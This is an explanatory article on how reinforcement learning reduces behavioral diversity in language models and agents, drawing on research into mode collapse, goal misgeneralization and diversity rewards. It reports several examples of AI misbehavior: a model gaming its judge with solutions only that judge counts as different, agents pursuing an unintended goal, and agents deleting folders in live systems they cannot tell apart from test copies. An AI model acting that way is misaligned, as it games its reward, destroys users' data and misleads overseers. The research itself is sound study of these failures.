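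## What reinforcement learning does to behavioral variation

A cloned molly behaves differently from her sisters, and her own behavior also changes from hour to hour. Language models likewise vary both from one model to another and within a single model, and the two kinds of variation are easy to confuse. Suppose a developer trains ten models with the same recipe and gives each the same unclear instruction 100 times. The models ask the user a question in 500 of the 1,000 responses and guess in the other 500. Each model may have asked half the time, or five models may have always asked while the other five always guessed.

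People who discuss diversity in AI may mean any of three things:

- **Variation among one model's outputs** is how much a single policy's behavior differs when it attempts the same task again.
- **Variation among training runs** is how much models differ when a developer trains them with the same recipe from different random starting points.
- **Variation among the models in use** is how much the finished models that people can choose from differ, including those from different companies.

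Most research on language models measures the outputs of one model at a time, which is like studying one bird instead of a population.

### Measuring variety

The usual measure of variety is entropy, in bits:

H = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a)

Here p(a) is the probability of action a. The entropy H is zero when a model always takes the same action, and highest when every action is equally likely. Raising 2 to the power H gives the *effective number* of actions, which is how many equally likely actions would have the same entropy.

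| Asks | Guesses | Gives up | Entropy | Effective number of actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33.3 percent | 33.3 percent | 33.3 percent | 1.58 bits | 3.0 |
| 80 percent | 10 percent | 10 percent | 0.92 bits | 1.9 |
| 98 percent | 1 percent | 1 percent | 0.16 bits | 1.1 |

Diversity collapse occurs when a model's behavior narrows to a few actions or solutions during training. A model that moved from the first row to the third would be a clear example.

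The total entropy of responses pooled from several models has two parts, the average entropy within each model and the entropy that comes from differences between models. Biologists split variance in a similar way to calculate repeatability. In the example with ten models, the total is 1 bit whether every model asks half the time or five always ask and five always guess. All of that entropy is within models in the first case and between models in the second.

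Counting different correct solutions can also mislead, because a more accurate model has more correct answers to count. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses the chance that two correct answers differ, 1 − Σ q², where q is each solution's share of the correct answers. Suppose one model is right 20 percent of the time and divides its correct answers evenly among four solutions. Another is always right but uses one solution 90 percent of the time and a second one the rest of the time. In eight attempts, the first model finds 1.35 different solutions on average and the second finds 1.57. But two correct answers differ 75 percent of the time for the first model and only 18 percent of the time for the second.

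### Why reward does not favor variety

A policy's average reward for a single choice can't exceed the reward of the best action. If acting boldly earns 0.6 and acting cautiously earns 0.5, any mixture of the two earns an average between those values. The same reasoning applies at each step of a longer task, so when an agent can observe everything relevant, there is an optimal policy that always takes the same action in the same situation. GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues (2026) note in *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* that most standard methods are designed to converge on such a policy.

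Choosing actions at random can help an agent that can't see everything or that faces a rival who adapts. A robot without memory might face two corridors that look identical, one with its exit on the left and the other on the right. If the robot always turns left, it never leaves the second corridor, but if it turns at random, it eventually leaves both. In rock-paper-scissors, a rival can easily beat a player who always makes the same move.

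A model can keep using two equally rewarded actions without losing reward, but the ordinary gradient still favors the more common one. Suppose a model solves a problem by method A 30 percent of the time, by method B 20 percent of the time, and otherwise fails. Both methods earn a reward of 1, and failure earns 0. Solving the gradient equation given earlier shows how these probabilities change as the model improves.

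| Share of attempts that succeed | Share of successes that use method A | Effective number of methods |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent, before training | 60 percent | 2.0 |
| 90 percent | 69 percent | 1.9 |
| 99 percent | 83 percent | 1.6 |
| 99.9 percent | 93 percent | 1.3 |

Method B falls behind even though it still works as well as it did at the start. Under the natural gradient, method A's share would stay at 60 percent.

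Chance also affects real training, because each update uses a limited number of attempts. If a model uses a method 1 percent of the time, about 92 percent of groups of eight attempts will not include it. D'Aliberti and colleagues give this as one reason collapse is hard to reverse.

Even if every model's outputs collapse, separate training runs may still differ from one another. When two methods start out almost equally common, chance can decide which one wins, so ten runs might split between them. When one method starts well ahead, it will probably win in every run. The first pattern appeared in the artificial fish and in the all-or-nothing runs with the key and the chest, which ended up with different behavior. The second appeared in agents trained on CoinRun, a simple video game, which learned the same unintended goal in run after run.

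### What varied environments do to a single policy

Whether varied tasks preserve varied behavior depends on whether the agent can tell the tasks apart. Suppose half of an agent's tasks take place in a test copy of a computer system and half in the live system. Deleting and rebuilding a broken folder earns a reward of 1 in the test copy and 0 in the live system. A careful repair earns 0.6 in both.

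| Policy | Reward in the test copy | Reward in the live system | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always delete | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Always repair | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 |
| Choose at random | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.55 |
| Delete in the copy, repair in the live system | 1 | 0.6 | **0.80** |

Training favors deleting folders in test copies and repairing carefully in the live system if the agent can tell which one it is in, and careful repair everywhere if it can't. If test copies made up 70 percent of the tasks, always deleting would earn an average reward of 0.7, and an agent that couldn't tell the systems apart would learn to delete folders in the live system too. In every case a single policy does best, so the developer never needs both a bold agent and a cautious one.

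A population spread across two habitats can keep both bold and shy animals when each habitat supplies a fixed share of the next generation. Ordinary training doesn't reserve a share for each environment, because rewards from all the environments change the same weights. A network too small to learn both behaviors might be an exception. Govoni and colleagues note that a network's capacity partly determines how well it keeps separate skills for separate tasks.

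### CoinRun and the right kind of variety

CoinRun was one of the first environments in which researchers tested how variety affects what an agent learns to pursue. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the game to measure how well agents cope with levels they have not seen. A character starts on the left, avoids obstacles and collects a coin at the far right. The software can generate an almost unlimited number of levels.

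Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on such levels and then moved the coin. The agents still avoided the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end. Getting the coin and running right had earned the same reward in training, and running right was apparently easier to learn. *CoinRun* (2023) reports a later test in which an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the relocated coin in 59.13 percent of levels, compared with 55.50 percent for a baseline agent. The small difference suggests that the trained agent was mostly running into the coin by accident.

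Those 100,000 levels varied in almost everything except the position of the coin. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2 percent of training levels, agents became much better at pursuing it, and randomizing its position in more levels helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of a level also learned to find coins elsewhere. But in a maze where a mouse searched for cheese, Langosco and colleagues had to vary the cheese's position over quite a large region before the agent stopped relying on the cheese's usual location.

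Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, explain why a little variety in training may not be enough. Suppose a mouse earns 1 for finding the cheese in a maze, and the cheese is in the corner in 99 percent of training mazes. A mouse that always runs to the corner averages at least 0.99. If training stops within 0.01 of the best possible average, it may stop at this policy, even if the cheese is nearly always somewhere else in the mazes the mouse meets later. By the same reasoning, recklessness with live systems lowers an agent's average reward only slightly if live systems are very rare in its training.

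Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose training the agent on levels where it has high *regret*, meaning its reward falls far short of the best possible in that level. A mouse that has learned to go to the corner instead of the cheese has high regret in mazes where the cheese is elsewhere, so it keeps meeting those mazes until it learns to look for the cheese. The researchers prove that an ideal version of this method prevents the agent from learning the wrong goal. In their experiments, existing versions did better than random levels but still sometimes failed. The method also requires a correct reward in the unusual levels, which is hard to provide if the designers never thought of them.

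More variety in these experiments made agents better at pursuing the intended goal, with no sign that it produced several goals side by side. Goals are also only part of a disposition. An agent can seek the coin recklessly or cautiously, and none of these experiments measured that difference.

Studies of language-model agents have also mostly measured success. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) trains two small Qwen models in five environments, including a web shop, a simulated household and a crafting game, to test whether their abilities carry over. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) comes closer to measuring behavior. It compares runs on two sets of coding tasks and examines how the agents' behavior changed, using about 11,000 recorded attempts from one run and 53,000 from the other. After training on the better set, the model solved 18 of 100 held-out problems that it had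 previously failed, and failed only one that it had previously solved. The analysis was meant to explain this gain in coding ability, not to study boldness or caution.

Çağatan and Zhao point out that outsiders can't isolate the effect of reward on the leading models because companies keep their training recipes secret. The field also lacks good measures of the training environments. According to the survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026), researchers have established ways to check whether an environment works correctly but have done much less work on evaluating its diversity.

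### Narrow examples and narrow play

Variety can disappear before reinforcement learning begins. Developers often first train a model to imitate good examples. Sha, Tan and Simchi-Levi (2026) studied this stage in *When Reasoning Narrows the Move*, using tic-tac-toe and three related games, in which a computer can work out every best move. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on positions from each game. They gave one version a single best move for each position and another version all the best moves, keeping the number of training examples the same. They then tested the models on 200 positions per game, asking for a move eight times in each.

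Models trained on single moves became more accurate but far less varied, and when they also wrote out their reasoning, they played the same move almost every time. Models trained on all the best moves kept more variety. When these models wrote out their reasoning, they were about as accurate on positions from the training set as the models trained on single moves, but they were often less accurate when they didn't.

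Good play does require some narrowing, since a good player avoids bad moves. Sha and colleagues therefore calculated the highest entropy that a player of a given accuracy could have. If a position has k best moves among n legal ones, and the player chooses a best move with probability p, the limit is

H_max = h(p) + p log₂ k + (1 − p) log₂(n − k)

where h(p) is the entropy of a choice between two outcomes with probabilities p and 1 − p. With four best moves out of six and an accuracy of 90 percent, the limit is 2.37 bits. Even a perfect player can have 2 bits, by choosing equally among the four best moves. The trained models fell well below their limits, and most of the loss came early in training, before they had become very accurate. Better play therefore can't explain all of it.

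Written reasoning also reduced variety by itself. It lowered entropy in 21 of 24 comparisons, and in the other three the models already played almost the same move every time. Sha and colleagues suggest that a model starts with a slight preference, which its written reasoning then strengthens. The games are small, and all the main models are versions of Qwen3-8B, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other models or to practical work.

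### Many right answers, one favorite

d'Aliberti and colleagues tested reinforcement learning directly. They built ModeBench, a set of problems with several correct solutions, from coloring a graph to planning meals from a limited pantry. A program checks whether an answer is correct and which solution it represents, so a mere change of wording doesn't count as variety.

Researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B with three versions of reinforcement learning on each of five kinds of problem, repeating every combination five times. The chance that two correct answers differed fell in 14 of the 15 comparisons. In the worst case, the model solved 73 of 128 Python problems in more than one way before training, and only 22 afterward. This is good evidence that rewarding only correctness can cause variation to collapse, because the comparisons are of the same model before and after training.

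The researchers also tested seven much stronger models from companies including OpenAI and Anthropic. On average, each used fewer than 1.5 effective solutions, on problems with as many as 355. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 128 difficult graph problems correctly on all eight attempts at each, but averaged only 1.16 different colorings per problem. Hundreds more attempts recovered few of the missing solutions. Since these were finished models, the results can't show how much of the narrowing came from reinforcement learning.

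### Different words for the same approach

A model's solutions can look varied when only their wording differs. In *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) had people judge whether pairs of correct mathematical solutions used the same approach. Common measures of diversity often did not match these judgments, because rewording a solution could raise the diversity score more than solving the problem in a different way.

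The researchers then used GPT-5.2 to sort solutions by approach. It agreed with the human labels 85 percent of the time, while two people labeling the same pair of solutions agreed 80 percent of the time. The researchers trained two Qwen2.5 models on mathematics, with either ordinary rewards or an added reward for some kind of variety, and counted the different approaches in 16 correct solutions to the same problem.

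| Reward during training | Answers right on the first try, 3B model | Approaches used, 3B model | Approaches used, 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 15.2 percent | **2.30** | **1.96** |
| Correctness only | 27.8 percent | 1.79 | 1.76 |
| Plus variety in estimated meaning | 26.5 percent | 1.85 | 1.51 |
| Plus variety in wording | 28.2 percent | 1.52 | 1.52 |
| Plus variety in equations | 29.3 percent | 1.88 | 1.57 |

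Every version of training reduced the number of approaches, and in the 7B model the added rewards made the reduction larger. Rewarding the smaller model for variety in wording increased that variety, but about 81 percent of the increase came from writing the same approach in more ways.

Lee and colleagues also had another language model judge the 3B model's solutions and reward it for using different approaches. This worked even less well, leaving between 1.43 and 1.50 approaches by GPT-5.2's count. In one version, the count fell by 18 percent according to the judge that gave the reward and by 38 percent according to GPT-5.2. The model had apparently learned to write solutions that only the first judge counted as different. A developer who rewarded an agent for varied behavior could likewise overestimate how much its behavior varies.

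### Do all models give the same answers?

If companies train their models with similar methods and text, the models might also become more alike. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time, and collected 50 answers to each request from every model. They converted each answer into a list of numbers meant to represent its meaning, then scored how similar the lists were, with 1 for identical answers.

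When one model answered the same request repeatedly, its answers had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79 percent of cases. Answers from different models had an average similarity between 0.71 and 0.82, depending on the pair. Two models sometimes wrote exactly the same motto for a social media page, though both models in Jiang and colleagues' example belonged to the Qwen family.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that these scores are hard to interpret. Answers to unrelated requests score close to 0.1, but any two metaphors about time share a subject and a format, which can raise their score even when the ideas differ. They found that 20 to 32 percent of pairs that answered the same request with different ideas still scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of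 the similarity is probably real. Neither study compared the models with people answering the same requests.

When Schaeffer and colleagues put the request to 15 newer models, 80.5 percent of the answers compared time to a river. They found 36 other comparisons, but most appeared only when a model listed several. Among answers that gave a single metaphor, the effective number of metaphors was 1.86. Time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tested, so this result overstates how alike models are in general.

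It is uncertain why different models give similar answers. Jiang and colleagues suggest that companies may train on the same text or on output from each other's models, and neither study isolates the effect of reinforcement learning. Similar answers also don't imply similar dispositions. Two models may both compare time to a river but differ in whether they check before deleting a file. The studies of agent traits found consistent differences between models in how they plan and whether they state their assumptions.

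### Methods that preserve variety

The oldest remedy is an entropy bonus, which adds the policy's entropy H to the reward with weight τ. For a single choice, the best policy then gives each action a probability proportional to exp(r(a)/τ), where r(a) is the action's reward. This keeps two equally good methods equally common, but it also gives some probability to every bad action. Suppose two methods each earn a reward of 1 and a destructive shortcut earns 0. With τ at 0.5, the agent takes the shortcut 6.3 percent of the time. Lowering τ to 0.2 reduces this to 0.34 percent, but an agent that faces the same choice 100 times in an episode still has a 29 percent chance of taking the shortcut at least once.

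d'Aliberti and colleagues avoid this by saving one correct example of each solution the model finds. During later training, the model practices all the saved examples equally often, however rarely it now produces them. In one set of tests with a very small model, the best version nearly doubled both the effective number of solutions and the chance of at least one correct answer in eight attempts, compared with a standard method. However, it can only preserve solutions that the model has already found, and it relies on a program that can recognize when two solutions differ.

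Developers can reward agents for distinct *trajectories*, the sequences of steps in each attempt. Fu, Cao and colleagues (2026) did this in *Explicit Trajectory Diversity for RL-Based Post-Training of LLM Agents*, using ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores. The developer first chooses what should vary, such as the places an agent visits or the kinds of action it takes. Each attempt then earns credit for how much it differs from the others in its group. A single bonus shared by the whole group would have no effect, because training subtracts the group's average reward.

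In one version of the training, the variety of actions rose by more than half, but the success rate fell from 91.6 to 86.8 percent. Another version, which measured the spread of the whole group, also increased variety and left the success rate unchanged. On tasks with several known solutions, agents trained for variety did 8.3 percentage points better when users ruled out some locations and 7.5 points better when something in the house stopped working as expected. But the credit for variety doesn't depend on success, so agents also receive it for unusual failures.

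A different approach starts from uncertainty about what people want. Suppose half of users prefer short answers and half prefer long ones. Each kind of answer then earns 0.5 on average, and ordinary training has no reason to keep both. GX-Chen and colleagues instead draw several answers and score only the best of them for each kind of user. If the model gives short answers with probability p, the average score for two draws is

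½[1 − (1 − p)²] + ½[1 − p²]

This is 0.5 when the model always gives the same kind of answer and 0.75 when it gives each kind half the time, so training now favors the mixture. In an experiment with mathematics problems and four preferred lengths, the method produced correct answers of all four lengths without losing accuracy.

The method has a drawback when preferences are uneven and each user sees only one answer. If 80 percent of users want short answers, the method's best policy for two draws gives short answers 80 percent of the time. A single answer then satisfies 68 percent of users, while always answering briefly would satisfy 80 percent. The developer also has to decide which preferences to include. If one of two preferences is for reckless behavior and has a weight of 10 percent, the best policy for two draws acts recklessly 10 percent of the time.

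These methods all make a single model's outputs more varied. To get lasting differences between agents, developers have to train a population of separate models. Some evolutionary computing methods keep the best candidate of each kind, which works like a habitat with a fixed number of breeding places. Training many models takes more computing power, and researchers who train agents together often make them share one network to save effort. Govoni and colleagues point out that this restricts individuality from the start.

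### When variety is worth having

Variety is most useful when someone can check the results and keep the best. Lee and colleagues found that sets of solutions covering more approaches gave better final answers than equally large sets covering fewer. Variety also helps when circumstances change, as in the household tasks. But when an agent acts only once and nobody can undo the result, an unusual action has to be safe on its own. d'Aliberti and colleagues warn that a distinct solution may be risky or costly even if it passes the automatic check.

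A developer might therefore want an agent that can repair a program in several ways but never deletes a user's only copy. A general bonus for variety, such as an entropy bonus, rewards variation both in how the agent repairs the program and in whether it deletes the copy. The developer would have to limit the bonus to successful, permitted attempts, and this limit would work only as well as the checks that identify them.

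Whether variety makes a group of agents safer depends on how many of them must fail to cause serious harm. Suppose each training run has a 1 percent chance of producing an unsafe model. Ten copies of one model have a 1 percent chance of all being unsafe, and otherwise all are safe. With ten models from independent runs, there is almost no chance that all ten are unsafe, but a 9.6 percent chance that at least one is. The varied group is safer if the agents vote on every action and a safe majority can overrule the rest, but the ten copies are safer if any one agent can cause a disaster alone.
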